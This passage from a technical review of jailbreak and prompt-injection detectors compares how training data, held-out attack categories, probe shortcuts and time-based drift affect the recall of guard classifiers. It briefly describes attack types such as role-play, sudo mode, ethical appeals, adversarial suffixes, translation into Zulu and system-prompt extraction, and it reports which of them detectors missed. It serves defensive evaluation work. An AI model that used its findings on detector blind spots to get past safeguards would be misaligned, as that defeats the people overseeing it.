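| 0 | None | 59.8% | 69.8% | 55.6% |
| 1 | Classical Chinese | **88.6%** | 74.7% | 64.2% |
| 2 | False territorial claims | **84.6%** | 76.6% | 54.8% |
| 3 | Dangerous safety advice | **94.8%** | 85.3% | 59.6% |
| 4 | Help with gambling | **89.8%** | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| 5 | Role-play | **87.0%** | **96.0%** | 63.0% |
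| 6 | Mathematical notation | **88.7%** | **94.3%** | **85.8%** |

Recall on each attack category rose by 16 to 29 points in the round that added that category to the training data. Recall on the symbolic-logic attacks fluctuated over the first five rounds, ending 7 points higher, then rose by 23 points when the guard trained on mathematical notation. The role-play attacks gained more from other additions, though their recall climbed to 85.3% in round 3 and then fell back to 79.6% in round 4.

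Recall on the classical Chinese attacks also moved by as much as ten points from one version to the next, long after the guard was first trained on them. The published scores include only one result per version, so a change of this size on an unseen category may be due to chance. A developer who compared only versions 0 and 3 would conclude that training on false claims and bad safety advice had helped the guard detect role-play.

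Ming and colleagues didn't hold the false-positive rate constant, but F1 on six general benchmarks stayed fairly stable, which makes a large rise in false positives unlikely. Three of the six additions (false territorial claims, dangerous safety advice and gambling) are harmful topics rather than attack techniques, so they test a somewhat different kind of coverage.

### When a higher F1 score is not higher recall

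For two of the categories, Ming and colleagues also report recall and false positives separately on prompts from real traffic.

| Category | Version | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Original guard | 42.6% | 17.8% | 52.4 |
| Gambling | After training on it | 98.9% | 1.5% | 98.6 |
| Role-play | Original guard | 97.4% | 66.9% | 84.1 |
| Role-play | After training on it | 97.7% | 1.7% | 98.4 |

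Both F1 scores rose sharply, but for different reasons. The original guard missed most requests for help with gambling, and it learned to catch them from the new data. It already caught nearly every harmful role-play prompt because it flagged most role-play prompts, including two-thirds of the harmless ones. Training on role-play added almost nothing to recall but removed nearly all the false alarms, a large improvement that recall alone would not show.

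F1 can also be fairly high when detection is poor. The test set for mathematical notation has 413 harmful prompts and 497 benign ones, so a guard that flagged every prompt would score 62.4. The original guard scored 57.95. The fifth version, which had trained on every category except this one, scored 68.67, about 6 points more than a guard that flagged everything. The sixth version scored 97.00.

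Results on earlier categories may also be stable because of how Sangfor trains and selects versions of the guard. It retrains the guard from scratch each time on all the data it has kept, which protects against forgetting. It deploys a version only if F1 is at least 95 on the new category and has not dropped by more than 5 points on any earlier category, so versions with larger drops would not appear in the results.

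In the role-play round, the first stage of training left the new version just short of the required score, so the system ran a second stage that penalised its remaining errors on all the accumulated data. F1 rose on all five categories in the training data but fell from 73.2 to 68.7 on mathematical notation, which the guard hadn't yet seen. This is a single run, but the drop is plausible because the second stage optimised only for accuracy on familiar categories.

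Other developers update an existing classifier instead of retraining it from scratch, which takes less compute but risks losing what the classifier had learned. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) updated a small classifier on a succession of new attacks. It typically reached its best detection rate on a new attack after two updates, and its F1 score on the original kinds of prompt stayed at about 85%. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that a fixed classifier eventually becomes ineffective as attacks evolve, so developers have to keep updating it.

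### Gaining one category and losing others

Tehabsim and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled experiment on MTK, the classifier that compares a prompt's hidden states with those of 1,600 reference prompts. MTK had missed nearly all the SAA attacks, which end in an adversarial suffix, on three of the four models it was guarding. The experiment tested whether different reference prompts would fix this.

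MTK's references are half benign and half malicious. At each layer of the main model, MTK ranks all of them by their distance from the new prompt and calculates the average rank of the k nearest benign ones:

r = (k + 1) ÷ 2 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ) ÷ k

Here mⱼ is the number of malicious references closer to the prompt than the j-th nearest benign one. For example, if the three nearest benign references rank first, third and seventh, r is their average rank, 11 ÷ 3, or about 3.7. MTK then checks whether the pattern of these averages across the layers is unusual for a benign prompt. Changing the references can therefore alter the score of every prompt, benign or malicious.

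Of the 800 malicious references, 600 came from one dataset. The team replaced 200 of those 600. In one version, the new references were SAA-style prompts that didn't appear in the test set. In a control version, they were more prompts from the same dataset. Each time, the team reset the threshold to flag 5% of benign prompts. The results below are averages over three sets of references.

| Model | SAA recall: original | SAA recall: control | SAA recall: SAA-style | Other eleven: original | Other eleven: control | Other eleven: SAA-style |
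|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |

On Llama 3, recall on SAA rose from almost zero to 100%, while average recall on the other eleven categories fell by about six points. The average over all twelve rose from 72.0% to 75.0%, so reporting only that figure would make the change look like a modest improvement in every category. On Vicuna, recall on SAA similarly rose while recall on the other categories fell. On Mistral, the SAA-style references lowered recall on SAA itself and nearly eliminated detection of the other categories.

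On Llama 2, recall on the other eleven categories fell by about five points with the SAA-style references, but it fell slightly more with the control's ordinary references, so the loss can't be attributed to the new category. On the other three models, recall on the other categories fell clearly more with the SAA-style references than with the control.

MTK's 200 SAA-style references replaced 200 ordinary malicious ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether the addition or the removal lowered recall on the other categories. A developer who added 200 new references and kept all the old ones might lose less recall, although the malicious references would then outnumber the benign ones. The result also may not carry over to a fine-tuned classifier, which learns weights from the examples instead of measuring distances to them. Sangfor's guard kept detecting its earlier categories when it was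 trained on new ones along with all the old data.

A classifier of this kind can be very sensitive to its references. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the references at random on Mistral and changed nothing else, recall on SAA ranged from 0% to 100%. On Llama 2, three entries with formatting errors often ranked close to SAA prompts. Across 50 runs with different random seeds, AUROC on SAA tended to be higher when the references included more of these entries. Researchers who compare just one set of references from before adding a category with one from after could easily mistake the effect of a random draw for the effect of the new category.

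### Taking data away again

An ablation tests the same question in reverse. Researchers start with the full training data, remove one part, retrain the classifier and measure how much performance drops. *WildGuard* (2024) reports an ablation for each of the four sources of prompts used to train its guard. All the figures are F1 scores for detecting harmful prompts.

| Source removed | Adversarial prompts | All prompts in the same test set | Average of public benchmarks |
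|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 88.9 | 86.1 |
| Generated adversarial prompts | 77.1 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Generated plain prompts | 85.7 | 89.8 | 83.6 |
| Prompts from real users | 84.6 | 88.7 | 83.9 |
| Prompts written by annotators | 84.5 | 86.8 | 84.8 |

Removing the adversarial prompts from the training data lowered the guard's score by 8.4 points on adversarial test prompts but by only 1.5 on public benchmarks. This is partly because the adversarial test prompts came from the same generating process as the removed data, while the public benchmarks came from elsewhere and contain many undisguised requests. The adversarial prompts were also the largest of the four sources, so removing them took away a lot of training data. Removing the generated plain prompts slightly improved results on the paper's own test set but lowered the average on public benchmarks by 2.5 points, so whether those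 prompts look useful depends on the test set.

In *Robust Safety Classifier Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2024) added an attack category by appending random strings to copies of their training prompts. The strings were a substitute for adversarial suffixes, which take a great deal of computation to find. Adding similar random strings to the test prompts lowered the F1 scores of classifiers trained this way by at most 0.2 points, while the score of an older classifier without such training fell from 70.5 to 47.2. The extra training data slightly lowered scores on the ordinary test sets.

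In *SusFactor*, Silverstein, Golub and colleagues present a classifier from 0DIN AI, a company that pays security researchers for new attacks and sells access to the attacks. They trained it on 68,935 prompts, including 3,426 attacks that researchers had submitted. They then trained a second version without those attacks and tested both on 338 successful jailbreaks and 100 benign prompts from JailbreakBench.

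| | With submitted attacks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed | 12.1% | 77.5% |
| Benign prompts flagged | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| AUROC | 0.954 | 0.733 |

Silverstein and colleagues emphasise that 5% of the data made a 65-point difference in recall. However, they kept the threshold at 0.5 for both versions of the classifier, and the version trained without the submitted attacks flagged one benign prompt while the other flagged nine. Lowering its threshold until it also flagged nine could not make it miss more attacks, so the difference at equal false-positive rates is at most 65 points. The drop in AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, shows that a good part of the loss is real.

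The submitted attacks were 5% of all the training data but 18% of the malicious examples. The team removed them without adding other attacks in their place, so the second version had fewer malicious examples as well as fewer kinds of attack. A replication would be useful because the team trained each version only once and the company has a commercial interest in the result, but it would be difficult because the data are private.

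Without the submitted attacks in its training data, the classifier missed between 85% and 96% of prompts ending in an adversarial suffix. It missed 31.9% of PAIR attacks, which read like ordinary English, compared with 11.6% when trained on the full data. The submissions included suffix attacks, while the public jailbreak collections in the training data apparently contained little that helped the classifier detect them. The simplest explanation for the gain is that the submissions supplied this missing category. The paper attributes the gain to the skill and realism of bug-bounty attackers, but to test this the team would need to add the same number of suffix attacks from an ordinary program and see whether the classifier did equally well.

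### Does variety matter more than volume?

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) argue in *GuardNet* that a classifier's robustness depends more on diverse training examples and a well-chosen threshold than on model size, and that the diversity of attacks matters more than the volume of data. Their evidence is a history of about a dozen versions of a small classifier.

F1 on held-out data rose from 0.46 to 0.87 when the developers added new datasets covering more languages and techniques. Stricter controls against overfitting then added only 0.048 with the same data. Dropping several datasets for licensing reasons lowered F1 by about 0.16, and longer training recovered just 0.023 of that.

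None of these steps separates the effects of variety and volume. The new datasets added both more examples and more kinds of attack, and the licensing problem removed both. A direct test would compare, for instance, training on 8,000 examples from one source with training on 1,000 from each of eight, using the same model and false-positive rate. Neves and colleagues don't report such a test. Peng and colleagues' comparison of repeated and varied examples comes closer because the training sets were the same size, but it varied the prompts within each strategy, not the number of strategies.

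The fourth version's result goes against the claim. It added four more collections of attacks, chosen to cover recurring weaknesses, but F1 on the company's own test fell from 0.87 to 0.74. That test has only 50 prompts, so chance may explain part of both this drop and the final version's headline score of 0.92. The final score also depended heavily on the threshold, since the same classifier scored 0.77 at the default setting. On 200 prompts from an outside benchmark, its best F1 was 0.714, and at the threshold that gave this score, it flagged 53% of the benign prompts.

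Neves and colleagues also tried to train a version of the classifier to sort prompts into 14 attack types and a benign class. It failed almost completely, with an average F1 of 0.14 across the classes. A classifier can evidently learn to flag attacks without learning the categories people use to describe them.

### Describing the categories to a judge

When a general language model acts as the judge, an operator can describe attack categories in its instructions instead of adding training data. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, giving GPT-5 a taxonomy of techniques added 13 detections and lost 2 among the 91 test cases. If the taxonomy made no difference, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

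It is less clear why the taxonomy helped. In a second experiment, the researchers asked GPT-5 to name the techniques in each conversation. Measured against the annotators' labels, its average recall for the seven broad families was 22% without the taxonomy and 26% with it. Because recall stayed low even with the taxonomy, some of the extra detections may have come from the judge flagging conversations more readily in general, rather than from recognizing specific techniques. Fomin's experiments with a smaller judge show that either explanation is possible. Naming a threat in the instructions raised recall and reduced false alarms, but casting the judge as a security analyst raised both recall and false alarms.

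The researchers had also refined the taxonomy using attacks from the same student exercise that supplied the 91 test cases, so the instructions described techniques they knew were in the data. To test whether the taxonomy helps more widely, they could delete one family from the instructions and measure detection of that family. They could then run the same instructions on harmless conversations that use role-play or claims of authority.

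## Do classifiers catch kinds of attack they were not trained on?

Classifiers sometimes catch kinds of attack they were not trained on. In the tests below, recall on attacks left out of the training data ranges from 0% to 100%, depending on the classifier and on how closely those attacks resemble the ones it trained on. Developers measure this with leave-one-out tests, in which they train the classifier without one family of attacks and then test it on that family. The equivalent test for a judge is to delete one family from its instructions.

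### Three ways to hold prompts back

In an ordinary random split, a researcher shuffles all the prompts and sets some aside for testing. Five-fold cross-validation does this five times, so that every prompt is in the test set once. The classifier still trains on other prompts from the same datasets, which often have the same authors and formatting as the test prompts.

In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the researcher trains on every dataset except one, tests on that one, and repeats the process until each dataset has had its turn. For dataset Dᵢ,

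resultᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on all the datasets except Dᵢ, and M is the measure of performance, such as recall. Seventeen datasets therefore require seventeen classifiers. A leave-one-category-out test uses the same formula, but Dᵢ is every prompt in one attack category, whichever dataset it comes from.

| Test | What stays out of training | What the classifier can still train on |
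|---|---|---|
| Random split | Individual prompts | Other prompts from the same dataset and category |
| Leave one dataset out | One whole collection | The same kind of attack from other collections |
| Leave one category out | One whole kind of attack | Other attacks from the same collections |

The two leave-one-out tests have different gaps. If a developer leaves out one role-play dataset, the classifier may still learn role-play from another dataset. If the developer leaves out all role-play prompts but every attack comes from one website, the classifier can still learn that website's style. To rule out both problems, the developer would have to leave out the category and test on prompts from a new source.

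### Seventeen tests on 105,000 prompts

Fomin ran a leave-one-dataset-out test on the 18 datasets described earlier. Two of them use the same password-extraction setup, so Fomin merged them, which left 17. The classifiers were linear probes on four language models.

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
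| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

(The two scores for the smallest model imply a gap nearer 17 points.) The official test sets included with some datasets didn't reveal the problem. The Llama probe's AUROC on them was 0.997, because the probe had trained on other prompts from the same sources.

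The probe's performance differs widely between datasets, which the AUROC of 0.912 does not show. Six of the datasets contain only attacks, so the probe's accuracy on them is its recall. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B at the default threshold of 0.5.

| Left-out dataset | Kind of attack | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Injections in an agent's tool outputs | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Plain harmful requests | 90.8% |
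| Mosscap | Password extraction | 79.4% |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 71.4% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with added context | 42.8% |

The probe missed more than half of the HarmBench prompts even though its training data included AdvBench, another list of harmful requests. Reading the hidden state at a later token raised recall on HarmBench to 65% but cut recall on LLMail from 71% to 29%. Choosing the token position by HarmBench recall alone would therefore have made the probe much worse at detecting the injected emails in LLMail.

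Results for one model also did not reliably predict results for another. The Llama 8B probe caught almost all of the InjecAgent attacks, but the Qwen 2B probe caught none. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, recall was 28.7% or 64.8%, depending on which layer the probe read. A lower threshold might have caught some of the missed attacks, since the best threshold varied from 0.01 on some left-out datasets to 0.73 on another. But an operator facing a new attack has no labelled examples for finding the best threshold.

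Unfamiliar benign text also caused false positives. The probe flagged 0.8% of test emails from the Enron company's archive when its training data included emails from that archive, and 17.4% when Fomin left the archive out. The two figures come from different samples of the archive, but the difference is far too large to be due to sampling. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports a similar problem when methods are trained on one dataset and tested on another. The mean false-positive rate was 47.3% for one method and 32.6% for a second, which missed more attacks.

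Combining scores from 17 separately trained probes may account for part of the fall in AUROC in Fomin's test. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, the combined ranking gets worse even when each probe ranks its own test prompts well. But some probes also ranked prompts poorly within a single dataset. For example, the AUROC was only 0.655 on BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, code and tables. The fall is also not explained by the many datasets that are entirely malicious or entirely benign, because the weighted gap was 12.5 points on five datasets with a real mixture of malicious and benign prompts.

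### Leaving out a whole category

Fomin then left out whole categories. Overall accuracy fell by another 2.6 points, but nearly all the lost recall was in one category.

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

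AdvBench and HarmBench produce similar hidden states, so training on one evidently helps a probe detect the other. The jailbreak result is harder to interpret. It could mean that the two jailbreak datasets have too little in common for training on one to help with the other. But two of the mixed datasets, which were not part of the jailbreak category, also contain jailbreaks, so the probe presumably still had some to learn from.

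Leaving out the other injection datasets from training, as well as LLMail, raised accuracy on LLMail by 9.9 points, so training on attacks with the same category label can lower accuracy. Results also varied more within categories than between them. Recall differed by 48 points between the two lists of harmful requests, while average accuracy differed by less than 9 points across the three attack categories when Fomin left out one dataset at a time.

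### Does the probe recognise the attack or the dataset?

Fomin suspects that the probes partly learn to recognise datasets. In 11 of the 17 datasets, every prompt has the same label, so a probe that recognises one of these datasets can label its prompts correctly in a random split. This doesn't help with a dataset that was absent from the probe's training data. An audit found no malicious prompt in more than one dataset, so copied attacks are not the explanation.

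To see whether the hidden states contain this information, Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset each text came from. It worked from the output of a sparse autoencoder, a program that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Ideally, each feature stands for a single concept, such as role-play. This classifier was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 89.1% for one using the raw hidden states and 5.6% for guessing.

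This shows that a probe could identify the dataset, but not that it does. To look for signs that it does, Fomin measured how much the probe's weights depend on individual datasets. The "retention" of feature j is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ ÷ wⱼ)

where wⱼ is the feature's weight after training on all the datasets, wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset i, and minᵢ picks the lowest ratio. If a feature's weight is 2.0 with all the data and never falls below 1.8 when a dataset is missing, its retention is 0.9. If leaving out one dataset cuts the weight to 0.2, its retention is 0.1. Fomin called features below 0.5 "shortcuts".

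By this measure, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. On Llama, the share ranges from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. A feature can also lose weight for a legitimate reason. Suppose one feature detects encoded text and nearly all the encoded attacks are in one dataset. A probe trained without that dataset would give the feature little weight, so its retention would be low even though it detects a real attack technique.

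Removing the 14 unstable features from the Llama probe hardly changed its mean AUROC on the mixed datasets, which went from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

A further experiment on the raw hidden states gives stronger evidence that the two kinds of information overlap. Fomin found the 16 directions in the hidden states that best distinguish the datasets and removed them. Overall performance fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by an average of 0.02. The effect varied widely between datasets. Performance rose by 21.4 points on LLMail and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Some of the information that identifies a dataset evidently also helps the probe identify attacks, so a developer can't simply delete it.

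That was one of seven standard remedies that Fomin tried. None came close to closing the gap.

| Remedy | Change in overall score (points) |
|---|---|
| Training a network to hide which dataset a prompt came from | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 dataset-identifying directions | −1.75 |
| Giving prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
| Balancing the attack categories | −0.8 |
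| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Removing the unstable features (on Gemma) | +0.7 |

Fomin tuned these methods only moderately, so a more thorough search might find better settings. Balancing malicious and benign prompts was unlikely to help because the original probes already used this balancing.

A later method, from *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), worked better. It adds a short instruction after the user's message asking the main model to classify the message, then reads the hidden state at the end of that instruction. Across nine left-out datasets containing attacks, this raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points on a Llama model and 3.2 on a Gemma model, but by only 0.6 on a Qwen model whose scores were already high. On Llama, AUROC for HarmBench rose from about 0.81 to 0.91. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well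 as asking for "malicious" or "benign", so most of the gain came from asking the model to classify the message. David and Fomin don't claim to have closed the gap.

### Bombs and bread

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test of what probes respond to. The researchers trained probes on seven language models to distinguish a set of harmful questions from the ordinary instructions in Alpaca. The probes were more than 98% accurate on other prompts from the same two sources. On datasets they hadn't trained on, their recall ranged from 0% to 30.5% for HarmBench and from 0.4% to 43.4% for AdvBench.

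They then trained probes on AdvBench and other lists of harmful requests, and had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in the requests with something harmless while keeping the grammar. For example, a request for instructions to make a bomb became one for instructions to make bread. A Llama 3.1 8B probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca flagged 79.4% of the harmless versions of AdvBench. It flagged only 4.0% after GPT-4o reworded them to remove AdvBench's phrasing, so the probe had learned to detect that phrasing. Alarming words also triggered the probes, which flagged between 40% and 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill (stop) a Python process.

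The probes could separate the training data largely by phrasing, since all the harmful requests came from one list and all the benign ones from another. Adding harmless requests phrased like AdvBench's would make that shortcut useless. Sangfor's training data similarly includes harmless requests that use attack techniques, as described in the previous section. The probe experiments used plain requests, so they don't show which shortcuts a probe would learn from jailbreaks.

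Outside researchers usually can't run leave-one-out tests on a finished guard, because they would have to retrain it and often don't have its training data. They can test it on newly written prompts instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guards on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy was 91% on the public prompts and only 34% on the new ones. It may have trained on some of the public prompts or on similar ones. The new prompts may also have been harder, though the other guards had smaller drops.

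### Leaving out one type of jailbreak

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) got much better results in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* by leaving out types of jailbreak instead of datasets. They used about 1,500 jailbreaks, nearly all from one published collection, and 13,735 ordinary prompts. Their classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small language model BERT, caught an average of 98.3% of the jailbreaks in 30 random splits.

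They then trained on all the types except one and tested on the missing type.

| Type left out | How it works | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Superior model | Tells the model to act as a more powerful one | 100% |
| Sudo mode | Claims to switch on unrestricted access | 100% |
| Simulate jailbreaking | Tells the model to act as if it were jailbroken | 96% |
| Character role-play | Gives the model a character to play | 96% |
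| Ethical appeal | Argues that breaking the rules is the moral choice | 92% |

The first three types belong to a larger group called privilege escalation, so when Hawkins and colleagues left one out of training, the classifier could still learn from the other two. The classifier missed 8% of ethical appeal prompts, compared with 1.7% of jailbreaks in the random splits. The researchers explain this by describing ethical appeal as the type least like the others. They conclude that a jailbreak is harder to detect the more its strategy differs from known ones.

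That is plausible, but five results are weak evidence for it. Hawkins and colleagues didn't measure how similar the types were, and results were as good on role-play as on simulated jailbreaking, even though none of the other four types closely resembles role-play. The role-play test also had the least training data, because role-play was the most common type and was left out of training. Only 10 ethical appeals were labelled by hand. Other classifiers, which were just over 80% accurate, assigned the remaining type labels, so the size and contents of each test set depended on automatic labelling.

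Labelling errors could also have made the test easier. If the automatic labeller mistook some ethical appeals for role-play, those prompts stayed in the training data when the team left out ethical appeals. Prompts that belong to more than one type could have stayed in the same way. The classifier could also have learned features that the jailbreaks share whatever their type, such as mentions of OpenAI or its policies, because nearly all of them came from the same collection. The test therefore shows that the classifier can recognise a new argument in a familiar style of prompt, but not how it would handle the same argument from a different source.

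An earlier study had less success with unseen attacks. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) left each of ten attack methods out of training in turn, and its probes' mean accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%. But those probes predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed, which is harder than telling a jailbreak from an ordinary prompt.

### Were the four held-out families really different?

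The highest score in a recent leave-one-out test comes from AdvGuard, a detector for a narrower kind of attack. It tries to stop users from extracting the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) left each of four attack families out of its training data in turn. Mean recall on the missing family was 99.98%, with no false positives.

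AdvGuard first checks each message on its own. It also links each message to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough. An attacker who keeps rewording the same request creates a growing cluster of linked messages. If a cluster has at least 30 messages and is unusually large or tightly linked, a neural network uses its shape and the strength of its links to classify it as an attack or not.

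The leave-one-out test measured how well this network classified whole clusters. Each test had about 2,000 clusters, half of them attacks, so the reported figures correspond to roughly one missed attack cluster in 4,000. The result is impressive for the task, but the four attack families all aim to extract a system prompt and all produce long series of similar messages. One family rewords requests, another searches for effective ones automatically, a third uses an AI agent and the fourth mutates existing prompts. The network receives only the similarity scores and the pattern of links, not the wording, and these may look much the same for all four.

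AdvGuard's results on familiar attacks support this reading. When Nayan and colleagues mixed individual messages from the same four families into ordinary traffic, without leaving any family out, recall ranged from 91.1% to 100%. Unseen attacks are unlikely to be easier to detect than familiar ones, so the leave-one-out test was probably an easier task. The network receives a cluster after most of the work of finding related messages is done.

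A better test of generalisation would use an attack that doesn't produce a large cluster. An attacker might extract the system prompt with one well-chosen message, spread the attempt over several accounts, or make each message look unrelated to the last. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that very short sessions and sparse attacks may evade early detection, and they exclude attacks spread across accounts from their threat model. The 99.98% result shows that AdvGuard can detect repeated extraction attempts written by any of these four programs. It is weak evidence of how well AdvGuard would detect a different method of extraction, and no evidence of how well it would detect jailbreaks.

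### Transfer depends on similarity, but similarity to what?

These results suggest that a classifier is more likely to catch an unseen attack if the attack resembles something in the training data. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found a similar pattern for detectors trained on text from one language model and tested on text from another. The best result, an AUROC of 0.95, was for two Qwen models of different sizes. Transfer between less closely related models was less consistent.

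But that study also found that transfer was often better in one direction. A detector trained on model A's text might do well on model B's, while one trained on B's text might do poorly on A's. Similarity between the models' text can't alone explain this, because it is the same in both directions. What a detector learns also depends on which clues are easiest to find in its training data. A model that complies readily may produce text with obvious signs of harm, and a detector that learns those signs can use them on other models' text.

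People may also judge similarity differently from how a classifier measures it. Tehabsim and colleagues took MTK's malicious references from lists of harmful requests, so MTK had no examples of the twelve attack methods in its test. On Llama 2, it still caught nearly all the jailbreaks collected from real users but hardly any of the requests translated into Zulu. The model's hidden states for the Zulu text were apparently very different from those for the malicious references, even though a person might think a translated request is closer to the original than a long jailbreak prompt is.

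One defence seems to need hardly any examples of jailbreaks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts selected parts of the main model so that it refuses attacks, rather than adding a separate classifier. It blocked 96.44% of attacks when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.58% when also trained on handwritten jailbreaks and adversarial suffixes. However, the main model may have learned to refuse some of these attacks in its original safety training. Whether an attack is "unseen" therefore depends on everything the system has trained on, including data that its latest developer never handled.

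### Defining "new" before the test

If a developer decides which attacks were dissimilar only after seeing which ones the classifier missed, no result could disprove the similarity rule. The developer needs to define "new" before seeing the classifier's results.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, offer one definition. A source, in their terms, is an attack method applied to a particular model, and it is new if none of the known sources explains the prompts it produces. They measure how far each prompt's hidden state is from the average for a known source, allowing for how much that source's prompts vary. They then compare this distance with those of other prompts from the same source:

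pₖ(x) = (1 + number of source k's calibration prompts at least as far away as x) ÷ (nₖ + 1)

Here nₖ is the number of calibration prompts from source k, where each source is an attack. Suppose a known role-play attack has 99 calibration prompts. If 49 of them are at least as far from the average as the incoming prompt, p is 0.5 and the prompt looks typical of that attack. If none are, p is 0.01 and the prompt looks unusual for that attack.

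A prompt that is unusual for one known source may be typical of another, so a low value for one source doesn't show that the prompt is new. For example, an encoded prompt looks nothing like role-play, but it isn't new if the training data contains the same encoding. Qian and colleagues average the evidence against each source over ten successive prompts, and their method raises an alarm only if even the best-fitting source fits badly three times in a row. They prove that, under their assumptions, a short series of prompts is enough to detect a source that differs clearly from every known one.

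In the experiments, this method recognised 45.8% of unseen sources as new, and another that uses the whole history of prompts recognised 64.8%. The missed sources may have been too similar to known ones, or the evidence may have been too weak to pass the threshold. A detector may therefore not recognise prompts from a newly named attack method as new.

A developer could apply the same idea to a fixed test set by measuring, before training the classifier, how far each left-out category is from the nearest category in the training data. The left-out category would also need clear boundaries. For a test on unseen encodings, that means removing every cipher and character code from the training data, including those inside role-play prompts. Otherwise, the test is closer to Peng and colleagues' "unseen variants", such as Morse code for a guard trained on other ciphers.

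The developer should also say what is new about the attack, such as its technique, goal, language or source dataset. Hawkins and colleagues tested new techniques from the same source, while Fomin tested new sources whose techniques often resembled those in the training data. If the developer reported recall and distance for several dozen left-out categories, readers could check whether recall falls as attacks become less familiar, and how quickly.

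## How long does coverage last as attacks change?

An unchanged classifier can lose coverage as attackers switch to new prompts. To measure how fast this happens, researchers train a classifier on prompts from before a certain date and test it on later ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* did this with ten months of jailbreaks from 2023. A classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Weekly retraining prevented nearly all the decline, but most of the attacks were copies of a few dozen templates.

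### What a split by date measures

A random split puts prompts from every month into both the training and the test data, so a classifier may train on December's attacks and then be tested on earlier ones from March. The test prompts can also be near copies of the training prompts. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100% accuracy on a random split in which 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt.

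Leaving out a whole category avoids this, but the researcher chooses the category, and it may be nothing like what attackers try next. A split by date instead uses whatever mixture of old favourites, variants and new inventions people used each month. The result is a curve:

R(t, k) = attacks from month t + k that the classifier flags ÷ all attacks from month t + k

Here t is the last month in the training data, k is the number of months since then, and the threshold keeps the false-positive rate constant. If R falls slowly as k grows, the developer can retrain less often. Counting only attacks that first appeared in month t + k would usually give a lower R, because old attacks often stay popular.

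Measuring how long coverage lasts requires data with dates, which most jailbreak collections lack. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot cannot show change over time, no matter how researchers split it.

A split by date can also mislead if the kind of attack changes with the date. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tests a defence that recovers harmful text hidden in images and passes it to a guard. The researchers built the defence in May 2026 and added four attacks in July. All four used images, while five of the seven earlier attacks used text, so the format could explain any difference between old and new. The researchers therefore also tested the two earlier image attacks separately. The defence had a statistically significant effect for eight of ten pairings of guard and target model on both the old and the new image attacks,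 so there is little sign that the date mattered.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet, Huang and colleagues built JailbreaksOverTime from 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts, dated February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the team confirmed them by hand.

They simulated the other 3,000 using 76 templates from archived copies of jailbreakchat.com, where users voted on which jailbreaks worked. They drew ten templates a day and added a different harmful question to each. About half the draws favoured the templates with the most votes, as a novice might, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might. The benign prompts came from WildChat.

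They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the first month and compared it with versions retrained every week.

| Classifier and test period | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained, whole period | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Never retrained, last month | 97.5% | 94.5% |
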